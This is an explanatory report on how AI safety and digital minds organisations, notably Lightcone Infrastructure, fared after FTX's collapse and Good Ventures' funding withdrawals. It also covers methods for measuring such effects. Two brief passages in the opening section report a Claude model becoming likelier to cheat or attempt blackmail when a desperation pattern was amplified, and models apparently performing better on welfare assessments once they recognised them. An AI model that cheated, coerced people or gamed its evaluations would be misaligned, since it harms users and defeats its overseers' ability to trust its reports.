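This spending mostly coincided with the loss of philanthropic money. Anthropic paid its own employees to study its own models, and had reasons to do so whatever Good Ventures decided. One reason was safety, since a company would want to know what makes its models misbehave even if it were certain that they felt nothing. The Digital Minds Newsletter's *Functional Emotions and the Pope's Encyclical on AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers found 171 patterns of activity inside a Claude model that corresponded to emotions. Strengthening the pattern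 for desperation made the model more likely to cheat on tasks or attempt blackmail, and strengthening the pattern for calm had the opposite effect.

There are partial exceptions. Anthropic's support for the 2024 report helped people outside the company, and one of its fellows might otherwise have applied to a foundation. But there seems to be no public record of an AI company paying the general costs of Eleos, the New York University centre or Rethink Priorities. Charitable money might even have helped the companies, because Longview offered to support internships and new posts at existing AI organisations.

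The companies' interest probably helped the nonprofits raise money. Longview pointed out in its 2025 announcement that 22 of the 123 pages in Anthropic's model card (technical report) for Claude 4 were about the model's possible moral status. Donors who had thought the subject too speculative could now see a leading developer taking it seriously.

Company research is also a poor substitute for independent work. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, criticised Anthropic's welfare assessment of two of its 2026 models. Measurements of the models' internal states suggested that they became markedly happier when they realised the welfare team was asking. He took this as evidence that models were learning to do well on the assessments. If he is right, someone without a stake in the results should check them, and that person would need funding from outside the company.

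### A larger field, still short of people

By 2026 the field had many more organisations. The Digital Minds Newsletter counted two new nonprofits in 2025: PRISM, which received seed money from the company Conscium, and the California Institute for Machine Consciousness. Early in 2026 Lucius Caviola started Cambridge Digital Minds, which studies how digital minds could affect society, and Cameron Berg founded Reciprocal Research to run experiments on AI consciousness. Several AI safety training programmes began accepting people who wanted to work on digital minds.

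Eleos hired Dillon Plunkett as chief scientist, advertised for research scientists and a head of operations, and planned its second conference for September 2026. It also helped review Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. New York University's centre gathered about 80 people in April 2026.

The digital minds field was still small relative to the questions it faced. For *Digital minds governance* (2026), Caviola and Austin Smith interviewed 29 experts about what society should do while nobody knows whether AI systems are conscious. They concluded that digital minds governance "barely exists as a field". Longview thought research comparing AI systems with theories of consciousness should be at least ten times larger. It said the main bottleneck was the small number of people working on digital minds, so more money alone might not have enlarged the field quickly.

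Some critics would not have wanted more of this research. Mark MacCarthy argued in a Brookings Institution piece that other problems deserve scarce resources more. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, wrote in 2025 that there was "zero evidence" of conscious AI and that systems which merely seem conscious are dangerous. Robert Long, who leads Eleos, replied that the research Suleyman cited had found no obvious technical barrier to building conscious systems in the near future. Longview's programme funds work both on the possibility of conscious AI and on the harm people might suffer if they wrongly believe a machine is conscious.

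### Good Ventures changes its mind

On 1 October 2025, less than 16 months after the withdrawals, Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures was again open to its recommendations on digital minds. Open Philanthropy's staff had not decided which programme would handle them or whether to invite applications publicly. Good Ventures would also consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and a couple of smaller areas, such as macrostrategy, case by case.

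Open Philanthropy did not explain the change, but Moskovitz's comments on Good Ventures' original announcement had allowed for the possibility. He felt in 2024 that AI safety deserved more of the foundation's attention "in this period of time", and hoped this would not always be so. By late 2025 other donors and several AI companies had taken up digital minds, so Good Ventures could join them without defending the subject alone. That would fit his earlier reasons for leaving, but he does not seem to have given it as a reason for returning.

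Staff at Open Philanthropy did not consider the reopening a huge change, because they were already working with more donors. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* supports this, reporting that the organisation directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, over twice as much as the year before. Moskovitz had predicted in 2024 that the withdrawals would push Open Philanthropy's staff to look for other funders, and that this would benefit the causes in the long run. The first prediction came true, but the letter's total covers every cause and does not show how much went to the areas he had left.

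As of late 2026, there seems to be no public record of a Good Ventures grant since the October 2025 reopening for digital minds, or for the right-of-centre policy and macrostrategy work that it had previously excluded. Some grants may be unpublished, and others may have gone to organisations under general headings. But when the Digital Minds Newsletter listed funding opportunities in June 2026, it included calls from Longview and the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports emerging technologies, and none from Coefficient Giving.

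### Right-of-centre AI policy

The outcome for conservative AI policy groups is much less clear. Neither Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, nor his critics named an organisation that closed or shrank because of Good Ventures' exit.

Money was also available from other donors. Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, wrote that Open Philanthropy regularly advised more than 20 other philanthropists who wanted to hear about work on catastrophic risks. When Habryka estimated that Good Ventures accounted for at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, Muehlhauser replied that this was untrue, including for his own team. A conservative group could therefore approach the same staff and get money from a different donor.

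It is unknown how many groups did so, because private donors don't have to announce their grants. A group that lobbies Republicans might also not want to advertise its connection with Open Philanthropy, given Moskovitz's support for Democrats. Outsiders would struggle to tell a group that replaced its funding from one that found none.

If Muehlhauser was right that good proposals were scarcer than money, Good Ventures' return would make little difference until people started more organisations. Habryka blamed the funders' own choices for that shortage. On his account, the effects of the withdrawals could last well beyond October 2025, because people who had concluded that the field's largest funder would not fund them would need a reason to reconsider.

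### Macrostrategy

The University of Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute, the best-known center for macrostrategy research, in April 2024 after years of friction between the institute and the philosophy faculty. Good Ventures announced its withdrawals two months later, so a fall in macrostrategy research that year would not by itself show the effect of the withdrawals.

This line of research continued. Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI, set out two possible budgets for the following year in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025). The basic plan would cost $4.1 million for the equivalent of about 13 full-time staff, and the larger one $5.1 million for about 16. Both work out at nearly $320,000 a person, including overheads. Forethought wanted to raise enough to last until June 2027.

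An organisation that can plan for 13 staff has other sources of income, and its donors were deciding whether it would grow. There seems to be no public record of whether Good Ventures contributed after it became willing to fund macrostrategy again. Smaller projects and independent researchers may have had a harder time, but nobody has published a list of them.

### The comparison with insects and shrimp

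Good Ventures stopped funding invertebrate welfare at the same time, and Rethink Priorities lost existing funding. Rethink Priorities (2024) warned donors that the exit made some of its work difficult to sustain. The Navigation Fund agreed to support Rethink Priorities' insect welfare work through 2026, but the organization's other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding.

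A single donor, The Navigation Fund, therefore kept one part of the programme going. Rethink Priorities was still publishing in autumn 2025, with work on insect sentience, the slaughter of farmed mealworms and shrimp welfare. But The Navigation Fund's commitment ends at the end of December 2026, and there is no public sign of what will replace it. Good Ventures did not mention animals in its October 2025 reopening.

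The same donor helped both fields, but digital minds research also gained support from Longview's grantmakers and interest from AI companies that wanted to use its findings. Those companies hired welfare researchers and asked nonprofits to assess their products far more than insect farming companies did.

### Why digital minds research survived

The length of the gap explains very little of the growth. Most of it happened while Good Ventures would not fund the subject, and no known grant from Good Ventures has contributed to the growth since.

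Other donors' money mattered more, partly because the field was cheap. If "a few dozen" meant about 40 people in 2025, and each cost $100,000 to $300,000 a year, the whole field would have needed $4 million to $12 million a year. The upper figure per person is close to Forethought's. Macroscopic alone gave about $30 million to all its causes that year, so a few interested donors could have supported most of the field without Good Ventures, though they could not have replaced its grants across all of AI safety.

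The Navigation Fund and Polaris had already made their largest known gift to the field when Good Ventures left, and there is no evidence that Berger's appeal brought them in, so calling their money a replacement would exaggerate Good Ventures' earlier role. If Open Philanthropy had opened its own digital minds programme, they might have given less, in which case the exit cost the field less than Open Philanthropy's lost budget. They might also have given the same amount, and the field would have had money from both sources.

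The field seems to have expanded so quickly mainly because outside interest grew. People were talking to systems that seemed to have feelings, and by 2026 the Pope had denied in an encyclical that AI has experiences, while Richard Dawkins had become convinced that Claude was conscious. This attention would have come without any foundation's help, and it gave researchers a larger audience and donors a reason to act soon. But researchers still needed salaries, and the early gifts meant that organisations were ready to make use of the attention.

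Good Ventures' money would probably have mattered most before May 2025, when there was no large call for people who wanted to enter the field. With it, some of them could have started a year earlier. If trained people were already the main shortage, as Longview believed, the delay may still have been affecting the field in 2026, when donors had more money to offer and AI companies were competing for the same few researchers.

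## How did Lightcone Infrastructure cope with losing both funders?

Lightcone Infrastructure is the clearest case of an AI safety organisation affected by both withdrawals. It lost existing donors, whereas most digital minds researchers lost money they had only hoped to receive. In 2022 its three main funders were the FTX Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and SFF. The Future Fund collapsed, and FTX's estate sued Lightcone. Open Philanthropy could no longer use Good Ventures' money to support it. SFF kept funding Lightcone, but because of the lawsuit Lightcone received only half of what SFF's evaluators recommended.

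Habryka leads Lightcone's core team of about seven people in Berkeley. They run LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, a companion site where researchers publish and discuss technical work. They also run Lighthaven, a former hotel they turned into a campus for conferences, courses and visiting researchers. LessWrong cannot pay for itself. Habryka estimated that advertising would bring in about $40,000 a year (20 million page views at $2 per thousand), while the site cost more than $1 million.

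### A hotel bought a week too early

FTX gave Lightcone about $4 million in grants between March and October 2022, mostly for LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and a shared office for people working on AI risk. That September, Open Philanthropy recommended another $4.5 million over two years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Lightcone Infrastructure*.

Lightcone was also buying a run-down hotel for $16.5 million to use as a campus. FTX covered a $1 million deposit but made no grant for the campus. Habryka later wrote that he had never planned for the campus to break even because FTX had encouraged him to expand aggressively. Jaan Tallinn lent Lightcone the purchase price and about $3.5 million for renovation. For the purchase, Lightcone owed him about $16 million "or-a-hotel", as Habryka put it in *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*. The sale went through on 4 November 2022, a week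 before FTX filed for bankruptcy.

Lightcone could not cut its costs as easily as an organisation that mostly pays salaries, because it now owed $1 million a year in interest however much it raised. It also could not yet earn much rent from its building, which had mould and water damage.

### The cuts of 2023

By early 2023 Lightcone had paid its builders and run out of money, and it stayed in the red until about the third quarter. That June, in *Lightcone Infrastructure/LessWrong is looking for funding*, Habryka asked for $3 million to $6 million. His rough budget allowed for clawbacks of between $0 and $4 million. He told one reader that donations that year would mainly affect whether Lightcone survived, not which programmes it ran.

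Habryka says Lightcone went from spending $8 million a year to $3 million. Much of that drop came from the end of building work. In more detailed figures from June 2023, he reported that Lightcone had spent $10.5 million over the previous year, with $6.25 million going to the campus renovation and about $4.25 million to everything else. He planned to spend $2.3 million the following year, excluding renovation and loan interest. By this rough comparison, the money for staff and programmes fell by almost half.

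The largest programme to close was the shared office, which cost about $110,000 a month in rent, food and contractors. Lightcone shut it in March 2023, and FAR AI, AI Impacts and Encultured had to find new premises. Habryka attributed the closure to his doubts about the effective altruist and AI safety communities rather than to money. In messages reprinted in *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, he told the office's users that he had lost trust in both communities and was no longer sure that helping them grow was good for the world. He had listed many of these doubts in October 2022, before FTX failed, though he said the collapse had strengthened them. His colleague Ben added that running two sites took too much of the team's attention. The office might therefore have closed even if FTX had survived.

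Open Philanthropy began to withdraw in the same year. Good Ventures' *Lightcone Infrastructure* (2023) dates Lightcone's last known award from the foundation to October 2023, eight months before Good Ventures announced that it was leaving some sub-causes. The two-year, $2.96 million award included $2.59 million for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and a $370,000 "exit grant" for Lightcone's other work, according to Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023).

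Open Philanthropy did not publish its reasons for the exit grant. According to Longterm Wiki, Habryka says Open Philanthropy grew more cautious about reputation between mid-2023 and early 2024, so the grant could have been an early result of that caution. But its staff may also have valued LessWrong more than the campus, and the office they had once supported was already closed. The 2024 decision went further by ruling out new Good Ventures money even for LessWrong.

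### The lawsuit and the settlement

FTX's estate demanded about $5 million from Lightcone, including the $1 million deposit, which Habryka said was still with a title company and had never belonged to Lightcone. Lightcone had spent or committed almost all of the other $4 million before the bankruptcy. It offered to settle for roughly $700,000, a large part of what it had left. The estate refused without a counteroffer and sued.

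Habryka had left some of the estate's messages unanswered in 2023. He spent months choosing a lawyer, and the lawyers he interviewed advised him to wait, which he later thought was probably bad advice. He had also asked Open Philanthropy and SFF for money to return to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined, and SFF's grant barely covered Lightcone's existing bills. Unlike the Alignment Research Center, Lightcone had little FTX money left to return, and its other donors had not replaced that money.

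By late 2024 Lightcone had settled for $1.7 million. Habryka described this as around half of the FTX money, though it is closer to 43% of the $4 million in grants. Legal fees were another 15%, or about $600,000. In total, Lightcone had to find roughly $2.3 million because of grants it had already spent. The case also took most of Habryka's energy for a year. It delayed his plan for a research institute modelled on Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, since an organisation being sued would have been a bad place to start one.

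Tallinn and SFF's parent organisation supplied the $1.7 million, mostly as an advance on future donations. Whenever SFF's evaluators recommend a grant to Lightcone, Tallinn pays half and keeps the other half to repay the advance, until he has kept $1.29 million. SFF would have to recommend $2.58 million in total before Lightcone could receive its grants in full again.

Habryka roughly estimated that Lightcone had about a sixth of its former funding left. He reasoned that two of its three funders from 2022 had gone, and that half of the third funder's support was paying for work FTX had originally funded. The estimate treats the three funders as equally large and leaves out new donors. In 2023, Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb gave $1 million each, and the blogger Scott Alexander gave $100,000.

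### The end of Lightspeed Grants

While Lightcone was looking for money to survive, its staff were helping to give away $5 million. *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* (habryka, 2023) invited requests for between $5,000 and $5 million. An application was meant to take an hour or two, and people who opted into a faster track would hear back within 14 days. About five evaluators judged the proposals. The money came from Tallinn and other donors, so Lightcone could not spend it on itself. Habryka also felt uncomfortable applying to a programme his own team ran.

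The announcement said there would probably be more rounds, but none seem to have followed. Habryka wrote in 2024 that the main obstacle to building better grantmaking systems was the lack of money for Lightcone's own staff. A year later he gave the same reason for doing little of this work in 2025. New projects lost one of the few funders that had appeared after FTX's collapse, even though its main donor, Tallinn, was still giving.

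### Rent from Lighthaven

Lightcone's campus, which had made it vulnerable, became its largest source of earned income. Habryka had expected revenue of about $1 million in 2024, but the campus earned $1.8 million.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Campus income | $1.8M | $3.2M |
| Running costs | $1.6M | $2.6M |
| Loan interest | $1.0M | $1.0M |
| Shortfall | $0.8M | $0.4M |

Lightcone put off the 2024 interest payment until 2025, so its donors had to cover two payments that year. The 2025 shortfall would almost disappear if the campus won an exemption from property tax, which costs about $300,000 a year.

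This income has its own risks. The research training programme MATS supplied about $1.2 million of it in 2025, more than a third, and planned to move to its own building in 2026. Habryka still expected a small rise in revenue because MATS paid less per day than almost any other client. Many clients are nonprofits in the same field and could cancel bookings if their own donors withdrew.

Lightcone also cut salaries, paying staff about half their usual amount on average for six to eight months in 2024. Habryka took no salary, and he did not think he could keep staff on those terms for long. He had also donated around $300,000 to Lightcone at the end of 2023.

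### AI 2027 and other new work

In 2025 Lightcone's designers built websites for other groups. The best known is for *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project about how very powerful AI might arrive. The site had more than nine million views that year, by Habryka's count. Lightcone also made the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

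These projects increased Lightcone's influence more than its income. The AI Futures Project paid about $100,000 for the work on *AI 2027*, less than Lightcone spent on salaries for it. Habryka claimed about 30% of the credit for the scenario's impact for Lightcone, while the AI Futures Project estimated closer to 15%. The website did give Habryka recent work to show donors, which mattered more now that he was raising money from the public.

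### Asking the public

In its first large public appeal, in late 2024, Lightcone sought $3 million and raised just over $2 million. It offered donors T-shirts, plaques and parts of the campus named after them. So many people wanted a bench with their name on it that Lightcone doubled the price to $2,000. Later grants from SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports effective altruist projects, helped Lightcone pay the overdue interest.

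In December 2025 Lightcone had less than a month's spending in the bank. Habryka wrote that it needed $2 million to continue as before, and that with less than $1.4 million he expected to close the organisation and sell Lighthaven. He would try to find a home for LessWrong's existing content, but did not expect to run the site on a much smaller budget. SFF offered to add 12.5% to donations of up to $2.6 million. The rate would have been 25% without the advance for the settlement.

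Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025) records $1,457,155 in donations, about $57,000 above the level at which Habryka expected Lightcone to close. SFF's match would bring that to roughly $1.64 million. The tally is undated and covers only one donation platform, so the total may have been higher. The tally still suggests that Lightcone's survival was in real doubt 18 months after Good Ventures' announcement.

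Lightcone was still running LessWrong and Lighthaven in late 2026, and had returned to grantmaking. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* describes a new platform, which has completed its first round, where donors can use the advice of experienced evaluators and split the cost of a grant without committing money in advance. Habryka had become interested in such a system partly because he expected Anthropic's employees to give away billions of dollars if the company went public, which it did in November 2026. In *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz and Balsa Research, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz replaced his usual guide to nonprofits with a shorter update focused on the platform. No public accounts seem to show whether Lightcone's finances are now secure.

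### Was Lightcone still worth funding?

Habryka told donors that Lightcone's old funders had left for reasons "mostly orthogonal to cost-effectiveness". This is plainly true of FTX, and also true of much of the money Lightcone lost from SFF, where about half the evaluators could not recommend Lightcone because they were friends with its staff.

Moskovitz's comments support Habryka on Good Ventures too, since Moskovitz wanted to stop funding the rationality community even if the grants seemed to do more good than harm. But he distrusted Open Philanthropy's judgement, so he may not have shared its staff's good opinion of Lightcone.

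That opinion was also more qualified than Habryka's summary of it. Eli Rose, who had worked on several of Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, thought LessWrong had done a lot of good for AI safety. He said Good Ventures had withdrawn before Open Philanthropy decided whether to renew its support, and he was not sure whether Open Philanthropy would have renewed it. He guessed that the value of each extra dollar falls faster at Lightcone than at many other grantees, and noted that LessWrong's users write most of its content. Even so, he thought many readers who shared Lightcone's goals could reasonably consider it one of their best places to donate.

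Open Philanthropy's surveys are little help in judging the value of giving Lightcone more money. In 2020 it asked people doing promising work what had helped them, and estimated that LessWrong had cost $46 for each point of impact, compared with $88 for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. These figures are averages for past spending, so they don't measure what another $1 million would add, and the survey was unlikely to include people whom LessWrong had put off AI safety. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave Lightcone $3,000 in 2024 but thought that money beyond the roughly $3 million it needed to avoid large cuts would probably do more good elsewhere.

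Mikhail Samin, a former donor, thought Lightcone could run LessWrong far more cheaply. He also regretted giving money to a campus that had hosted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and might rent space to AI companies for recruiting. Another critic valued Lighthaven but thought LessWrong encouraged groupthink and drew writers away from independent blogs. Mowshowitz disagreed with such critics and made Lightcone his first choice for donations in 2025. He disclosed that he sat on the board of the Center for Applied Rationality, which Lightcone used to be part of.

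In the 2024 appeal, Habryka called Lightcone perhaps the most cost-effective organisation working on AI risk, but he also wrote that the wider community's harms might be as large as its benefits. A donor who took that doubt seriously could have turned Lightcone down even without worrying about reputation.

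## Can the two withdrawals be read as natural experiments?

A case history like Lightcone's can rarely separate the effect of losing a funder from everything else that happened. Economists try to isolate such effects with natural experiments, events outside the researcher's control that change conditions for some groups but not others.

To show that a funder's exit harmed its grantees, a researcher needs an exit that was unrelated to how those grantees would have fared if the funder had stayed. She also needs a comparison group of similar organisations that did not rely on the funder, and an outcome she can measure in both groups, such as annual spending.

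FTX collapsed because it had used its customers' money, which was almost entirely unrelated to the prospects of the Future Fund's grantees. But the Future Fund chose whom to support, and many of its grantees were new projects that might have closed anyway. A fair comparison group would contain equally young projects with other funders.

Good Ventures' exit is much harder to use as a natural experiment, because Moskovitz dropped topics he had doubts about. If other donors shared those doubts, groups working on those topics would have struggled to raise money even if Good Ventures had stayed, and a researcher would overestimate the harm his exit caused. The opposite error is possible with digital minds research, which grew quickly after June 2024, mostly because of outside interest. A naive comparison with other fields would make it look as if losing the largest potential funder had helped.

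Good Ventures' exit is also hard to date precisely, because Lightcone got an exit grant months before the announcement and some topics reopened the following year. FTX's grantees, by contrast, lost their funder within about a week.

### Difference-in-differences

The usual method is called difference-in-differences. The researcher takes the change in the affected group and subtracts the change in the comparison group over the same period. For many organisations over several years, the equation is:

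Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + β(Eᵢ × Postₜ) + εᵢₜ

Y is the budget of organisation i in year t. The constant α differs by organisation and accounts for lasting differences such as size. The constant λ differs by year and accounts for anything that affects every organisation equally, such as a recession. E is exposure, the share of the organisation's budget that came from the funder before it withdrew. Post is 0 before the withdrawal and 1 afterwards, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The researcher wants to estimate β, the effect of the withdrawal on an organisation that got all its money from that funder, compared with one that got none.

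Suppose two invented organisations, Amber and Birch, each spend $1 million in 2022. Amber gets half its money from a funder that fails that November, and Birch gets nothing from it. In 2023 Amber spends $700,000 and Birch spends $1.1 million. Amber's budget fell by $300,000 while Birch's grew by $100,000, so the estimated loss is $400,000. Dividing by Amber's exposure of 0.5 gives a β of −$800,000. This means Amber's budget was 80 cents lower for every dollar the failed funder had supplied, and other donors replaced the remaining 20 cents. Using only Amber's accounts would give a loss of 60 cents per dollar.

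The answer depends on the parallel trends assumption, which is that Amber's budget would have changed by as much as Birch's if the funder had survived. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether the two groups' budgets changed by similar amounts in earlier years. The Future Fund was open for less than nine months, and many of the projects it backed were too new to have earlier budgets to check.

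### When the comparison group loses money too

The method also assumes that the funder's failure did not affect Birch. In AI safety it probably did, because Open Philanthropy raised its funding bar for everyone. Suppose both organisations would have grown to $1.3 million if the funder had survived, but Birch reached only $1.1 million because the remaining funders had become more selective.

| | Amber | Birch | Estimated effect on Amber |
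|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 budget | $1.0M | $1.0M | |
| 2023, if the funder had survived | $1.3M | $1.3M | $0 |
| 2023, after the failure | $0.7M | $1.1M | −$0.4M |
| 2023, if another funder also moves $0.2M from Birch to Amber | $0.9M | $0.9M | $0 |

After the failure, Amber is $600,000 worse off than it would have been and Birch is $200,000 worse off. The method subtracts Birch's loss from Amber's, which gives an estimate of $400,000. In the last row, another funder gives Amber money that would otherwise have gone to Birch. The two organisations have still lost $800,000 between them, but the estimate is zero.

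Something like the case in the last row probably happened in 2023, when Open Philanthropy took on some of FTX's grantees while applying a stricter standard to its own. Its other grantees would therefore make a poor comparison group. The fall in Meta's share price also hurt those grantees, which would shrink the estimate further.

A researcher could instead choose organisations that never apply to the same donors, such as university labs funded by government grants, but those labs differ from a two-person nonprofit in most other ways. Similar organisations are more likely to compete for the same money, especially in a field with few funders. Difference-in-differences will therefore tend to understate dependence most in fields with the fewest donors.

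The error could also go in the other direction if Birch hired researchers whom Amber could no longer pay, and so gained from the failure. In 2023 money was scarcer than good projects, so this effect was probably smaller.

### ChatGPT and effective altruism's reputation

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Over the following year, newspapers and governments began to discuss AI risk, and AI companies hired many more people. A Future Fund grantee who gave up independent research in 2023 might have run out of money or accepted a much better-paid job.

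The year term in the equation removes ChatGPT's influence only if ChatGPT helped exposed and unexposed groups equally. It probably didn't, because groups that advised governments had more to gain than those working on abstract theory. The Future Fund also funded biosecurity, which ChatGPT helped far less. If exposed biosecurity groups fell behind unexposed ones by about as much as exposed AI groups did, ChatGPT is unlikely to explain the gap among AI groups.

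The scandal also damaged effective altruism's reputation. *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* (AnonymousEAForumAccount, 2023) compiles public measures of the movement's activity and finds a broad decline after the bankruptcy. Cryptocurrency prices had already been falling for a year, so they explain a sudden change in November less well than the bankruptcy does. But we cannot tell from the timing how much of the decline came from lost money rather than lost trust.

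Surveys give some idea of how much trust was lost. *FTX Community Response Survey Results* reports that about half of respondents to Rethink Priorities' December 2022 survey said the crisis had given them concerns about the movement's central organisations and their leaders. Of the 951 people who rated their satisfaction both before and after the collapse, 43% became less satisfied, usually by one point on a ten-point scale, and 4% became more satisfied, according to a comment on *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* by someone with access to the data. A year later, according to *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*, trust in key organisations had fallen slightly further, and 46% of respondents wanted the movement to change more because of FTX.

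Outsiders seem to have cared less. Of 233 Americans who had heard of effective altruism, only 18 mentioned FTX when Rethink Priorities asked what the term meant or where they had come across it. Nobody seems to have surveyed machine-learning researchers, whose opinion matters more to AI safety groups that want to hire them.

FTX's collapse damaged trust in a way that losing a funder would not by itself. A donor's death or change of mind would take away the money but leave reputations intact. Using 2022 to predict the effects of such an exit therefore requires separating the effects of lost money from those of lost trust.

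### Closed projects and small numbers

Projects that closed often left no financial records, and omitting those projects can hide the whole effect. Suppose ten exposed projects each spent $100,000 before the collapse, then four closed and six carried on as before. Average spending across all ten would fall by 40%, but a researcher who could find figures only for the six that stayed open would conclude that nothing had changed.

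Even with full records, there would be few organisations to compare. If yearly budget growth varies between organisations with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, which is plausible for small nonprofits, the difference in average growth between 11 exposed and 11 unexposed organisations would have a margin of error of about 42 points. With 76 organisations in each group (the Future Fund had made 76 AI grants by June 2022), the margin would still be about 16 points.

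FTX also failed only once, a problem that having more grantees would not solve. Its grantees all lost their funder in the same week, so comparing them with other organizations can't separate the effect of that loss from anything else that affected the two groups differently that winter.

### Why the Future of Humanity Institute closed

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, shows how easily a researcher could blame the wrong cause. Open Philanthropy was its most important funder, and it worked on macrostrategy, a topic that Good Ventures stopped funding in June 2024. But FHI had already closed that April. Yearly figures would not show this order, so the withdrawal could look like the cause of the closure.

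The history doesn't support reading the two withdrawals as natural experiments. Sandberg's insider account, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), reports that Open Philanthropy gave the institute (FHI) £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. FHI never spent a large part of the second grant. The Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, had little capacity to process new staff, and in 2020 it froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. The freeze began about two years before FTX failed, while FHI still had money it could not use.

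*Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, by the journalist Tom Ough, provides more evidence that money was not the main constraint. It describes a pandemic forecasting project that a donor offered to fund. The university's rules made the grant too difficult to accept, and the project never expanded. FHI had about 40 staff at its peak, but by June 2022, months before FTX's collapse, it had shrunk to its 2017 size.

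The collapse may still have hurt FHI's standing, as Ough believes, but other things hurt it too. In August 2021 a senior researcher, Owen Cotton-Barratt, resigned with a letter criticising Bostrom's management. The letter reached the faculty, and Bostrom thought it "set us back administratively by about a year". In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a racist email he had written in 1996. Oxford suspended him, cleared him that August, and later told him the email had played no part in the closure. Toby Ord, another senior researcher, called FHI's end "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes.

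The Global Priorities Institute is the closest we have to a comparison group for FHI. It belonged to the same faculty and was still open when Ough wrote in November 2024, so the faculty had not closed every unusual institute. Ough describes it as less eccentric than FHI and easier for other academics to understand. This suggests that FHI clashed with its hosts, but one surviving institute is weak evidence, and most of the detailed testimony comes from FHI's side.

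The case that money could have saved FHI is stronger. The Centre for the Governance of AI had left Oxford in 2021 and done well, and a rich donor might have paid for the rest of FHI to follow. But Ough reports that staff discussed leaving and were reluctant to give up their connection with Oxford. Neither withdrawal deserves much of the blame. A study of the field would need to record why each organisation closed as well as when.

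### What happens when a government cuts research funding

Economists have measured similar losses far better elsewhere. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) used grant records from 22 American universities for 2001 to 2017. It identified 61 federal programmes, each tied to a narrow research field, whose funding fell by at least 40% in one year and later recovered. Researchers counted as exposed if more than half their funding had come from one of those programmes before the cut. This gave about 1,300 exposed researchers and 16,700 others whose programmes had never had such a cut.

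Their equation is similar to the one above, but it uses a yes-or-no measure of exposure and includes a separate term for each department in each year, so they compared people in the same department at the same time. The exposed and unexposed groups looked alike before the cuts, and their federal funding had followed similar paths. Babina and colleagues argue that, because the cuts were temporary, they reflected politics and budget problems rather than a lack of new ideas in the field.

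| Outcome for exposed researchers | Change after the cut |
|---|---|
| Federal funding | −28% |
| Private funding, in fields that had any | +29% |
| Total funding | −14% |
| Publications | about −15% |
| Chance of working at a university | about −30% |
| Chance of joining a brand-new high-tech company | about −80% |
| Chance of being an inventor on a patent | roughly doubled |

Federal money made up about 80% of these researchers' funding, so a 28% fall in it would have cut their total by about 22% if nothing had replaced it. The total fell by 14%, which very roughly implies that other sources replaced a bit more than a third of the loss. After FTX failed, the remaining AI safety funders raised their giving by about half of what the Future Fund had committed. The two cases differ enough that the similarity may be a coincidence, but both suggest that partial replacement is normal.

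Some of the results are less certain than others. The drop for new companies looks dramatic because few people join one in the first place. The chance fell by about 0.18 percentage points, from 0.23% a year. Babina and colleagues warn that their yearly estimates for publications are noisy, and they counted only biomedical journals. The missing papers tended to be basic research that other scientists would have cited often.

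The most useful finding for AI safety may be that the exposed researchers' own federal funding stayed low even after programme budgets had returned to normal, which took less than three years. Researchers who had recently won a grant were hardly affected, because they did not need a new one during the shortage. By the same logic, a Future Fund grantee who received all her money in September 2022 should have done much better than one whose first payment was due in December.

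Average losses were probably larger for FTX's grantees than for federal grantees, because the Future Fund lost all its money while the typical federal programme lost about half. Professors also keep their jobs when a grant ends, unlike independent researchers living on regrants.

Even a short funding gap can do harm. Tham (2020) studied laboratories whose grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, were renewed late. Over the two years around the delay, these labs cut their spending by more than 20% in an average month and by more than 90% in the worst one. Most of the cut was in pay, and labs with other grants cut less. Open Philanthropy aimed to answer FTX's grantees within six weeks, but even a successful application could have come too late for a project with no other donor to keep its staff.

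### What it costs to redirect a scientist

When Good Ventures dropped a topic, the people working on it could look for another donor, leave research or switch to something Good Ventures still funded. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, suggests that it takes a lot of money to get scientists to switch topics. He studied NIH calls for applications on particular topics, and compared how much money each call offered with how closely it matched a scientist's past work.

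A simple comparison would understate scientists' interest in money, because a generous call attracts more rivals and lowers each applicant's chances. Myers therefore estimated how many others a scientist would expect to apply, and then how likely she was to apply given that competition. In *The Economics of Science*, a set of lecture slides, Myers (2024) reports an elasticity of about 0.1, meaning that a 10% increase in expected funding would move a scientist's topic by only about 1% on his measure of similarity. An earlier version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that a modest change of direction would take an extra $1 million a year, four times the usual funding.

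How closely a call matched a scientist's past work mattered much more than money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to a call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Myers also found that scientists who changed direction tended to stay with the new one.

If AI safety researchers behave in the same way, few people would have moved from a dropped topic to a favoured one. A study of topic changes alone would miss most of the harm, because the people affected would have left the field or carried on with less funding.

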